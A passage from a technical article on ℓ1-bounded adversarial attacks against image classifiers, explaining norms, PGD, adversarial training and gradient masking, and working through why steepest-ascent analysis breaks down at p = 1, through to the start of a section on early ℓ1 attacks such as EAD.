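# Adversarial perturbations bounded in the ℓ1 norm, and how they differ from other ℓp attacks

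## Norms, budgets and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output for it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change people hardly notice could make an image-classifying network mislabel a picture, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. The change is called the perturbation. Researchers nearly always limit its size, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus.

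In an ℓ1 attack, the absolute changes to all the numbers that make up the input may not add up to more than a fixed budget. The attacker can divide this budget among a dozen drastic changes or thousands of tiny ones, and this wide choice accounts for much of the difference between ℓ1 attacks and the better-known ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has d = 3,072 numbers, or coordinates. Researchers scale each coordinate to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full strength). An 8-bit image file has 256 levels per colour value, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart. A perturbation δ is a second list of 3,072 numbers, positive or negative, which the attacker adds to the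 first. Every coordinate of the sum must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image, a restriction known as the image box.

A norm reduces the list δ to a single size. The ℓp norms share one formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes. At p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images. As p grows, the largest change increasingly determines the norm, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 0.7, the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4.

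The ℓ0 count is the number of non-zero entries in δ, here 2. It is not a true norm, because halving δ does not change the count. For colour images, the count can be of pixels or of individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Other work counts each changed colour value separately, which can give a figure up to three times as high for the same image.

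The budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. All the perturbations within budget form what mathematicians call a ball, though only the ℓ2 ball is round. With two coordinates the ℓ∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three coordinates the shapes are a cube, a solid sphere and an octahedron. What matters later is where the corners lie. Every corner of the ℓ1 ball sits on an axis, where one coordinate has taken the whole budget and the others have not moved. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, every coordinate has moved by the full amount. In 3,072 dimensions the ℓ1 ball has 6,144 corners and the ℓ∞ ball has 2 to the power 3,072. (The ℓ0 count gives no solid shape at all: with two coordinates and permission to change one, the allowed set is the pair of axes.)

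The customary budgets for CIFAR-10, which Croce and Hein (2021) give in *Mind the Box*, are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. These numbers look wildly unequal, but they measure different things. Some arithmetic makes them comparable:

| Budget | Largest possible change to one coordinate | Largest equal change to all 3,072 coordinates | Total change in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 12 | 1 (the image box allows no more) | 0.0039, or 1/256 | 12 |
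| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0090, or about 2.3/255 | 27.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 96.4 |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 is therefore enough to move 12 coordinates from 0 to 1, which turns four black pixels white. It is also enough to change every coordinate in the image by 12/3,072 = 1/256, slightly less than one brightness level. The four-pixel change has an ℓ2 norm of √12, or about 3.5, which is about seven times the ℓ2 budget, and it exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of about 32. The change of 1/256 to every coordinate fits inside both of those budgets, since its ℓ2 norm is about 0.22 and its largest single change is about an eighth of the ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every coordinate by the full 8/255 has an ℓ1 norm about eight times the ℓ1 budget. None of the three balls contains another, so a guarantee for one does not by itself cover either of the others.

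A small norm only roughly indicates that two images look the same. Four white pixels in a 32 × 32 photograph, for example, can be plainly visible. Croce and Hein justify ℓ1 by arguing that such sparse changes leave most of the image untouched and so should not alter the decision, whether or not people can see them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that ℓp limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits because they provide a test with a precise criterion for passing, and a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, though one that passes may fail too.

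### Stepping uphill and back into the ball

To find a good perturbation, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, and can use the training loss L. This loss is low when the network confidently gives the right label and high when it does not. The gradient of L with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each coordinate. Each slope is the rate at which L changes as that coordinate increases slightly.

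Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how much an attacker can exploit these slopes in high dimensions. Suppose a model multiplies each of n coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of coordinates, even though none of them moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, it is about 96m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method applies it in one step, moving every coordinate by ε according to the sign of its slope. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered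 digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps. (The name comes from minimisation. The attacker here climbs.) Write S for the set of images that lie within budget of the original and inside the image box, g for the gradient at the current image xₜ, and η for the step size. Each round consists of a step and a projection:

u = xₜ + η · s(g)

xₜ₊₁ = the point of S nearest to u

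The function s turns the gradient into a step direction. For ℓ∞ it takes the sign of each gradient entry, for ℓ2 it scales the gradient to length one, and for ℓ1 the locally best step changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope.

The projection brings the image back when a step carries it out of bounds, and it too depends on the norm. Without the image box, the ℓ∞ projection clips each oversized change to ±ε, and the ℓ2 projection shrinks all changes in proportion. The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. Suppose the budget is 1 and a step produces changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from the first two and setting the third to zero leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. Because it removes the smallest changes, the ℓ1 projection tends to concentrate a perturbation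 even when the step before it did not.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but their evidence came from ℓ∞ balls and doesn't establish this for gradient attacks in general. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found PGD inefficient with an ℓ1 budget and designed a replacement.

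PGD works within a fixed budget ε. Another family of attacks searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the evaluator then checks whether its norm is within ε. An attack may also be targeted, if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, or untargeted, if any wrong label will do.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model and its parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access, but can send the model many trial images and observe its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute network in the hope that it transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. White-box attacks can be much stronger. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0%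 of images correctly under seven steps of white-box PGD, but 64.2% when the perturbed images came from the same attack on an independently trained copy.

### Training against attacks, and measuring the result

Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, with θ for the network's parameters and y for the correct label:

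minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the trainer's problem, the outer minimum. It runs an attack such as PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the images the attack produced. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the attack only approximates it, and a poor approximation can leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle the images those attacks produced but showed no robustness against PGD.

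Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose label the attack changes. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For instance, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 9,497 of 10,000 clean images correctly. An adaptive version of PGD with an ℓ1 budget of 4, a third of the usual budget, succeeded on 96.04% of those images, which leaves a robust accuracy of 0.9497 × 0.0396, or about 3.8%.

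Both figures depend on the attack as well as the model. When an attack fails on an image, a stronger one might still succeed within the same ball. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation in the ball, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Errors of this kind can be much larger than ten points. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner broke it on 100% of images with better attacks. For ℓ1, Croce and Hein re-tested a network with a published robust accuracy of 59.6% and measured 7.6%.

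When PGD fails to find adversarial examples that do exist, the cause is often gradient masking, which means the model's gradients are no longer useful to an attacker. A defence can cause this by adding randomness or by including an operation with no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

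Athalye and colleagues also consider it suspicious if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if random search succeeds where gradients fail, or if a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, which has strictly more information. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 tests include a clear example of the last of these, a network that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. It classified 79.4% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy stayed between 72.6% and 78.9% under three separate white-box attacks of 100 iterations each. A black-box attack based on random search reduced its accuracy to 20.2%.

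Adversarial training does not reliably prevent gradient masking either. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gradient attacks together, and it seemed to resist all of them, but its accuracy was 52% under attacks that use no gradients.

### How many coordinates carry the change

Since an ℓ1 budget leaves the division of the change open, describing an ℓ1 perturbation takes a second number besides its norm. The simplest candidate is the support size, the number of coordinates that change at all, which is the ℓ0 count over colour-channel values. (Many papers call this number the "sparsity" of a perturbation or a step, so that, confusingly, a higher sparsity means a less sparse change.) Support size treats a coordinate that moves by a thousandth the same as one that moves from 0 to 1. Effective support, also known as the participation ratio, gives small changes less weight:

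effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

A perturbation can use an ℓ1 budget of 12 in two extreme ways. The concentrated perturbation changes 12 coordinates by 1 each. Its ℓ1 norm and squared ℓ2 norm are both 12, so its effective support is 144/12 = 12. The spread perturbation changes all 3,072 coordinates by 1/256 each. Its ℓ1 norm is also 12, but its squared ℓ2 norm is 3,072/256² = 0.046875, so its effective support is 144/0.046875 = 3,072. In both cases the effective support equals the support size, as it does whenever all the nonzero changes have the same magnitude.

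Support size and effective support can differ widely when a perturbation mixes large and tiny changes. Suppose ten coordinates change by 1 and the other 3,062 share the remaining 2 units equally, at about 0.00065 each. The support size is 3,072, the same as for a completely spread-out perturbation. The effective support is 14.4, which is much closer to the number of changes one would see on a screen. Rounding the image to 8 bits would remove the 3,062 tiny changes and cut the support size to 10, while the effective support would only fall from 14.4 to 10.

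Real attacks fall between the extremes. Shirian and colleagues ran the adaptive PGD attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Its successful perturbations had a median effective support of 37.2, and the largest change to any coordinate had a median of 0.306. When they limited the change in each coordinate to 16/255, the attack found perturbations of about the same ℓ1 norm with a median effective support of 90.2.

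## Why the analysis of gradient attacks fails at p = 1

At each PGD step, the attacker uses the gradient g to choose the step v of a fixed size that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear nearby. A linear loss would rise by ⟨g, v⟩ = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d·v_d, so the steepest-ascent step for an ℓp norm is the v that maximises ⟨g, v⟩ subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ 1.

For every p strictly between 1 and infinity, this problem has exactly one solution for any non-zero gradient, and a small change in the gradient changes the solution only a little. Neither is true at p = 1, so some of the standard theory of gradient attacks fails there.

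### The steepest-ascent step

Hölder's inequality limits how large ⟨g, v⟩ can be:

⟨g, v⟩ ≤ ‖g‖_{p*} · ‖v‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1

The number p* is the dual exponent of p. It is 2 when p = 2, 3 when p = 1.5 and 11 when p = 1.1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the two sides are equal exactly when each vᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and |vᵢ|^p is proportional to |gᵢ|^(p*). Taking the p-th root makes |vᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(p*/p), and p*/p equals p* − 1 by the definition of p*. Scaling the result so that ‖v‖ₚ = 1 gives the step:

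vᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(p*−1) / ‖g‖_{p*}^(p*−1)

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the formula this way. At p = 2 (where p* − 1 = 1) and p = ∞ (where p* − 1 = 0), the formula gives the usual PGD steps.

The exponent p* − 1 equals 1/(p − 1), so it grows quickly as p falls towards 1. A large exponent magnifies the differences between slopes. The table shows the effect on a gradient with two nearly equal slopes and one small one, and on the same gradient with the first two entries swapped. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the two steps.

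| p | Exponent | Step for g = (3, 2.9, 0.1) | Step for g = (2.9, 3, 0.1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (0.719, 0.695, 0.024) | (0.695, 0.719, 0.024) | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 2 | (0.651, 0.608, 0.0007) | (0.608, 0.651, 0.0007) | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 10 | (0.621, 0.442, 10⁻¹⁵) | (0.442, 0.621, 10⁻¹⁵) | 0.25 |
| 1.01 | 100 | (0.969, 0.033, 10⁻¹⁴⁸) | (0.033, 0.969, 10⁻¹⁴⁸) | 1.32 |
| 1 | infinite | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.41 |

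As p falls toward 1, the change in the third coordinate soon becomes negligible. The second coordinate continues to change until p is much closer to 1, because its slope is 97% as steep as the first's. At p = 1.1, it still changes 71% as much as the first coordinate, and only very close to p = 1 does the step change almost nothing but the first.

When the two partial derivatives largest in magnitude are nearly equal, swapping their values barely changes the gradient or the step at p = 2. At p = 1, the step jumps from one vertex of the ℓ1 ball to another, so it changes a different input coordinate.

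### What fails

Three different properties fail at p = 1, and it helps to keep them apart.

One problem is that the best step may not be unique. If the gradient is (3, 3, 0.1), the steps (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both raise the linear approximation by 3, as does any mixture of them, such as (0.7, 0.3, 0). Roth and colleagues by convention divide the step equally among the tied coordinates, but note that any other mixture would do as well. The problem arises only when coordinates tie exactly for the steepest slope, which is rare when a computer works to seven or more digits.

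Continuity is a bigger problem, because it fails near ties as well as at them. For any small positive t, the gradients (3 + t, 3, 0.1) and (3, 3 + t, 0.1) have no ties, so no tie-breaking rule affects them. Their steps are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) however small t is. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the two steps converge as t shrinks to 0.

The ℓ∞ step has the same two defects in a milder form. When a slope passes through zero, its sign flips, and at exactly zero either sign is equally good, but only that coordinate of the step changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, the sign step has an ℓ2 length of about 55. Flipping one sign moves it by 2, which is less than 4% of its length, compared with 141% for the jump at p = 1.

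The third property is strong convexity of the squared norm. A function F is strongly convex with constant m > 0 if its value halfway between any two points x and y is below the average of F(x) and F(y) by at least (m/8)·‖x − y‖². The function ½‖·‖ₚ² is known to be strongly convex with constant p − 1 for 1 < p ≤ 2, when distance is also measured in the ℓp norm. This constant falls to 0 at p = 1. At the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the function equals 0.5 for every p. At their midpoint (½, ½), it equals 0.25 for p = 2, 0.315 for p = 1.5 and 0.441 for p = 1.1. For p = 1 it equals 0.5, the same as at the two endpoints, so no positive m satisfies the definition.

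Many convergence proofs for gradient methods use strong convexity to limit how much the steps can change. Mirror descent, a family of methods built around a chosen norm, can use the step v that maximises ⟨g, v⟩ − ‖v‖ₚ²/(2η), which weighs the gain in loss against the squared size of the step. If the gradient g then changes by some amount, measured in the dual norm, the step changes by at most η/(p − 1) times that amount. The factor 1/(p − 1) is 1 at p = 2, 10 at p = 1.1 and 100 at p = 1.01. At p = 1 the bound is infinite, so it no longer limits the change in the step.

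The steepest-ascent step jumps at p = 1 because the ℓ1 ball has corners. A lack of strong convexity alone would not cause these jumps. At p = 3, the function ½‖·‖ₚ² is not strongly convex either, since moving from (1, 0) to (1, t) raises it by only about t³/3, yet the steepest-ascent step is unique and continuous.

A well-known way to avoid the vanishing constant is to analyse the ℓ1 ball with a p slightly above 1, commonly p = 1 + 1/ln d. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.125, so the factor 1/(p − 1) is only about 8, and the ℓ1 norm of a vector is at most 2.5 times its ℓp norm. Convergence theory is therefore still possible at p = 1, but a proof cannot measure steps in the ℓ1 norm itself and rely on the square of that norm being strongly convex.

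### What survives

The linearised problem is, if anything, easier at p = 1 than at other values of p. The attacker finds the largest absolute value among the d slopes, which is also the greatest possible gain. If several slopes tie, the corresponding steps all achieve that gain.

The Euclidean projection is also still well defined at p = 1. Every point outside the ℓ1 ball has exactly one nearest point in it in Euclidean distance, because the ball is closed and convex, even though it has corners. The projection is continuous and never moves two points further apart. Croce and Hein cite algorithms for computing it whose running time grows only as d log d.

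An attacker can therefore avoid the jumps by adding a multiple α of the plain gradient and leaving the rest to the projection. Take g = (3, 2.9, 0.1) again, with a budget of 1 and a start at the original image. For α = 1 the projection subtracts 2.45 from the first two entries and sets the third to zero, which leaves (0.55, 0.45, 0). Swapping the two slopes gives (0.45, 0.55, 0), a small move. For smooth losses, the textbook proof that projected gradient methods with small enough steps approach a stationary point covers this procedure at p = 1 just as it does at p = 2. (Networks built from the usual ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks, so strictly speaking they fall outside the proof at any p.)

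Large steps bring the jumps back. At α = 5 the projection gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), and from α = 10 onwards it gives (1, 0, 0), the vertex that the steepest-ascent formula picks.

The linearised problem still has a solution at p = 1, but that solution moves only one coordinate per step. Croce and Hein remark that this works badly when the attack has few iterations, and practical ℓ1 attacks usually move many coordinates at once.

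### Adversarial training as operator-norm regularisation

Roth and colleagues proved a theorem about PGD training that covers p = 1, so it is a useful test of how much a formal result can guarantee in that case.

The theorem links adversarial training to an older idea, which is to penalise a network during training for being too sensitive to its input. Before a classifier names a class, it produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes of all these scores. It has one row per class and one column per input coordinate, so for CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Its (p, q) operator norm is the largest change in the scores, measured in the ℓq norm, that any input change of ℓp size one can cause if the network is linear:

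‖J‖_{p,q} = the maximum of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1

Operator-norm regularisation adds a multiple of this number, computed at each training image, to the ordinary training loss.

The adversarial training in the theorem differs slightly from the min-max version of Mądry and colleagues. It minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a multiple of the attacker's objective, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q. The attacker tries to maximise this distance between the perturbed and clean scores.

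The theorem makes two strong assumptions. First, the network must be exactly linear over the whole ball of allowed perturbations. A ReLU network is linear in any region where no unit switches on or off, but these regions may be small. Second, the step size α must be infinite, so that the perturbation after projection depends only on the current gradient. Under these assumptions, for p and q in {1, 2, ∞}, PGD training coincides with operator-norm regularisation that computes the norm by the power method, an iterative procedure.

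Half of this is almost immediate. In a linear region f(x + δ) − f(x) equals Jδ, so the attacker's true maximum is ε·‖J‖_{p,q}, and both trainers are minimising the same thing. The theorem adds that the two iterations match step by step. Each round of the power method goes forward through the network and back again:

1. Compute the score change Jv for the current v, and turn it into a direction u in score space. For q = 2 this means scaling it to length one.
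2. Compute Jᵀu, the gradient of the score change in direction u with respect to the input.
3. Replace v by the steepest-ascent step for that gradient.

PGD with an infinite step matches the power method only when p is 1, 2 or infinity, because PGD effectively applies the steepest-ascent formula twice, once in choosing the step and once in the projection after the infinite step. This raises the slopes to the power (p* − 1)², while the power method raises them to the power p* − 1. The two exponents are equal only when p* − 1 is 0, 1 or infinite. At p = 1.5, for example, PGD would raise the slopes to the fourth power and the power method to the second.

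At p = 1 the proof also has to deal with ties for the steepest slope. Roth and colleagues use their equal split here too, but the projection doesn't produce that split. Suppose the current perturbation is (0.8, 0.2), the budget is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). A step of any size adds the same amount to both coordinates, and the ℓ1 projection subtracts it again, so the perturbation stays at (0.8, 0.2) and never becomes (0.5, 0.5). The claimed equivalence at p = 1 therefore needs a gradient without such a tie. This is a small repair, and Roth and colleagues make a similar assumption for the ordinary spectral norm (p = q = 2), where they take the largest singular value to be unique because, they argue, rounding errors break ties.

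The linearity assumption is harder to accept at p = 1. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget, an ℓ1 attacker can change a colour value from 0 to 1, which could switch many units on or off. Roth and colleagues found that the correspondence held approximately, even well beyond a single linear region, but they tested it only with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. With a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, they tuned the penalty until clean accuracy was about the same under both kinds of training (83.6% and 84.6% for ℓ2, 82.9% and 83.0% for ℓ∞), and the resulting networks were about equally robust.

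### A power method that gets stuck

For p = 1, the (1, q) operator norm of the Jacobian J is the largest ℓq norm of any of its columns. Since ‖Jv‖_q is a convex function of v, it reaches its maximum over the ℓ1 ball at a corner, and applying J to a corner gives one column of J, up to its sign. For CIFAR-10, ten backward passes, one per class, give the whole Jacobian, and comparing its 3,072 columns then gives the norm. Roth and colleagues' table of operator norms lists the computation as NP-hard for p = 2 with q = 1, and for p = ∞ with q = 1 or 2, so no efficient exact method is known for those cases.

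Yet the power method can miss even this simple answer. Suppose there are two input coordinates and two classes, and the columns of J are (1, 0) and (0.1, 2). Their ℓ2 lengths are 1 and about 2.0025, so the (1, 2) norm is about 2.0025 and the second coordinate is the one to attack. If the method starts at the first coordinate, with v = (1, 0), the score change is the first column, (1, 0), which already has length 1. Backpropagating it gives the gradient (1, 0.1). At p = 1 the steepest-ascent step picks the larger entry, so the new v is (1, 0) again. Every later round repeats this one, and the method returns a norm of 1, about half the true value.

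At p = 2, with the same start, the first round gives a v proportional to (1, 0.1). The small second entry survives, and the next round can build on it:

| Round | Second entry of v relative to the first, p = 2 | The same ratio, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.74 | 0 |

The ratio at p = 2 goes on rising towards about 30, where the method has found the true maximum for the ℓ2 ball.

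Replacing the one-coordinate step with a gentler one would not help from this start, because the corner is a local maximum on the ℓ1 ball. Moving a share t of the budget from the first coordinate to the second changes the squared length of Jv from 1 to 1 − 1.8t + 4.81t², which falls at first and rises back above 1 only when t exceeds about 0.37. Plain gradient steps followed by projection therefore stay at the corner too. On the ℓ2 ball, the same point is not a local maximum, because the second coordinate can take a small amount while the first loses almost nothing.

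With q = 2, the method switches from one column to another only if the other column's component along the current column's direction is longer than the current column. Here the second column is twice as long as the first, but the two are almost perpendicular, so the second's component along the first is only 0.1.

Starting from a better point, (0.8, 0.2), solves the problem in this example. The gradient there is proportional to (0.82, 0.882), so the method moves to the second coordinate in one round. PGD normally starts from a random point, so the example does not imply that ℓ1 attacks usually fail. But it shows that the equivalence theorem does not guarantee that either procedure finds the worst perturbation at p = 1, because both can follow the same path to the wrong corner.

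### Why Auto-Frank-Wolfe needs p greater than 1

Some researchers want perturbations for values of p between 1 and 2. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, wanted to show people how a photograph would have to change for a classifier to put it in another class. With an ℓ1 budget, their method gave single pixels extreme, unnatural colours, and with an ℓ2 budget it altered the background, so they chose p = 1.5. In their user study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged 94 images of each kind and rated the p = 1.5 images realistic 38.2% of the time, against 33.8% for ℓ2 and 23.5% for ℓ1.

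PGD was no use to them at p = 1.5, since there is no efficient projection onto that ball. They turned to the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. In each round it finds the point s of the allowed set where the linear approximation is highest, and moves part of the way there:

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)·xₖ + γₖ·s

The new point stays in the allowed set because the set is convex. With γₖ = 1, the method would jump all the way to s, just as PGD does with an infinite step. The Auto-Frank-Wolfe version sets γₖ to M/(2 + √k) in round k and adjusts M, which is at most 2, during the attack.

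To find s, the method has to solve the steepest-ascent problem with one complication, the image box. Let γᵢ, without any connection to γₖ, be the room that coordinate i has left in the direction that raises the objective. Write w for the gradient, tᵢ for the size of the change to coordinate i, and μ for a price per unit of tᵢ^p, which the method sets so that the total comes out at the budget. Each coordinate can then be handled alone, by maximising

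|wᵢ|·tᵢ − μ·tᵢ^p

The derivative is |wᵢ| − pμ·tᵢ^(p−1). Setting it to zero gives tᵢ^(p−1) = |wᵢ|/(pμ), and solving for tᵢ brings in the exponent:

tᵢ = the smaller of γᵢ and (|wᵢ| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1))

Without the cap γᵢ, this is the Hölder formula again, because 1/(p − 1) equals p* − 1. At least one version of the text of *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) omits this exponent from the formula. Read literally, that version would make every uncapped change proportional to its slope for every p, which is right only at p = 2.

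At p = 1 the exponent requires dividing by zero. The expression to maximise becomes (|wᵢ| − μ)·tᵢ, which is linear in tᵢ and has no peak between its endpoints, so each coordinate either stays where it is or moves as far as the limits allow. This problem is simpler and has a different solution, for which Boreiko and colleagues refer to Croce and Hein.

So the restriction comes from this formula, not from the Frank-Wolfe method. *Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for the Exact Sparse Problem* (2018) runs the method on an ℓ1 ball to find sparse solutions of linear equations, and each round moves towards one corner of the ball. *SAIF*, a 2022 attack, also describes the ℓ1 ball by its corners when it sets out the method. If the perturbation starts at zero, k rounds of this kind can change at most k coordinates. *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (2025) notes that, in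 general, Frank-Wolfe solutions combine only a few corners of the allowed set, so they are sparse whenever the corners are.

Duhme and colleagues wanted to follow how the properties of attacks changed as p went from 2 down to 1. They used Auto-Frank-Wolfe above p = 1 and the adaptive PGD of Croce and Hein at p = 1, so any difference at p = 1 could have come from the change of algorithm. To separate the effect of p from that of the algorithm, they also ran Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 to approximate ℓ1. They went no lower because the calculation became numerically unstable. The instability probably comes from the exponent 1/(p − 1), which is 1,000 at p = 1.001. A coordinate whose slope is 90% of the steepest should then change by 0.9 to the power 1,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, times as much as the steepest coordinate, and single-precision arithmetic rounds that factor to zero.

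The constraint at p = 1.01 is close to the constraint at p = 1. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation of ℓ1.01 norm 1 has an ℓ1 norm between 1 and about 1.08. The attack's steps differ more. At p = 1.01, the size of each coordinate's change is proportional to the 100th power of the size of its slope, so a coordinate whose slope is 1% below the steepest still gets 37% as much change. At p = 1 it gets none. An attack at p = 1.01 can therefore spread its steps over several nearly tied coordinates where the exact ℓ1 step would change only one.

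### The best linear step and the worst perturbation

The best ℓ1 step changes a single coordinate, but the most damaging ℓ1 perturbation may need to change many, depending on the loss. If the loss is convex in the perturbation, changing one coordinate is enough. Every point in the ℓ1 ball is a weighted average of corners, each of which changes one coordinate, and a convex function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values, so no point in the ball can beat the best corner. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in this way. Leaving the image box aside, an attacker can do no better against such a classifier than to use the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value.

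Even when the loss is convex, the best linear step may lead to the wrong corner, as it did when the power method got stuck. A neural network's loss need not be convex in its input, and then the maximum may not be at a corner. For example, the loss δ₁δ₂ on the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 is zero at all four corners, because one coordinate is zero at each. Its maximum is ¼, at (½, ½) and (−½, −½), where the attacker divides the budget equally between the two coordinates.

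A product may look artificial, but two ReLU units are enough for the same effect. Consider the score

1 − max(0, ½ − δ₁) − max(0, ½ − δ₂)

The score rises with each coordinate until that coordinate reaches ½, after which increasing it further has no effect. Putting the whole budget into one coordinate gives a score of ½, while (½, ½) gives 1. Such diminishing returns favour spreading the change across coordinates, and a ReLU network can have them.

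Croce and Hein expect the highest losses to lie mostly on the low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, which for the plain ℓ1 ball means that few coordinates change. That may well be right for trained image classifiers, but it is an empirical expectation and does not follow from the shape of the ball.

Ties between slopes are rare, but they occur at exactly the points that a spread-out attack is trying to reach. In the product example, both slopes of δ₁δ₂ are ½ at (½, ½). Slopes tie in the same way at any maximum of a smooth loss on the boundary of the ℓ1 ball where several coordinates have changed. If one of those coordinates had a steeper slope than another, the attacker could increase the loss by moving a little of the budget to it, so all the changed coordinates must have slopes of the same size. The steepest-ascent step at p = 1 is therefore not unique at these points.

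Near such a point, whether the attack reaches the maximum depends on the step size. From (0.6, 0.4), where the second slope is steeper, a one-coordinate step of 0.4 followed by projection leads to (0.4, 0.6), and the next step leads back, so the attack never reaches the maximum. A step of 0.2 instead reaches the maximum, (½, ½), immediately. With an infinite step, as in the operator-norm theorem, the perturbation alternates between the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the loss is zero. Frank-Wolfe with γₖ = ½ goes from the corner (1, 0) to (½, ½) in one step. Although each of these steps targets a single coordinate, some produce an evenly divided perturbation.

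## The first ℓ1 attacks, 2017 to 2020

An attack that moves one coordinate per step needs at least 100 gradient computations to change 100 colour values. The early ℓ1 attacks avoided this by changing more than one coordinate per step. The elastic-net attack (EAD) took ordinary gradient steps on all coordinates at once and then shrank every change, which set the small ones back to zero. SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues kept the steps sparse, but changed a chosen group of coordinates in each one.

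### EAD: gradient steps followed by shrinkage

Before EAD, the ℓ1 version of the fast gradient method took a step along the gradient divided by its ℓ1 norm. The norm affects only the step's length, so the step points in the same direction as the ℓ2 step and, like it, changes nearly every coordinate.

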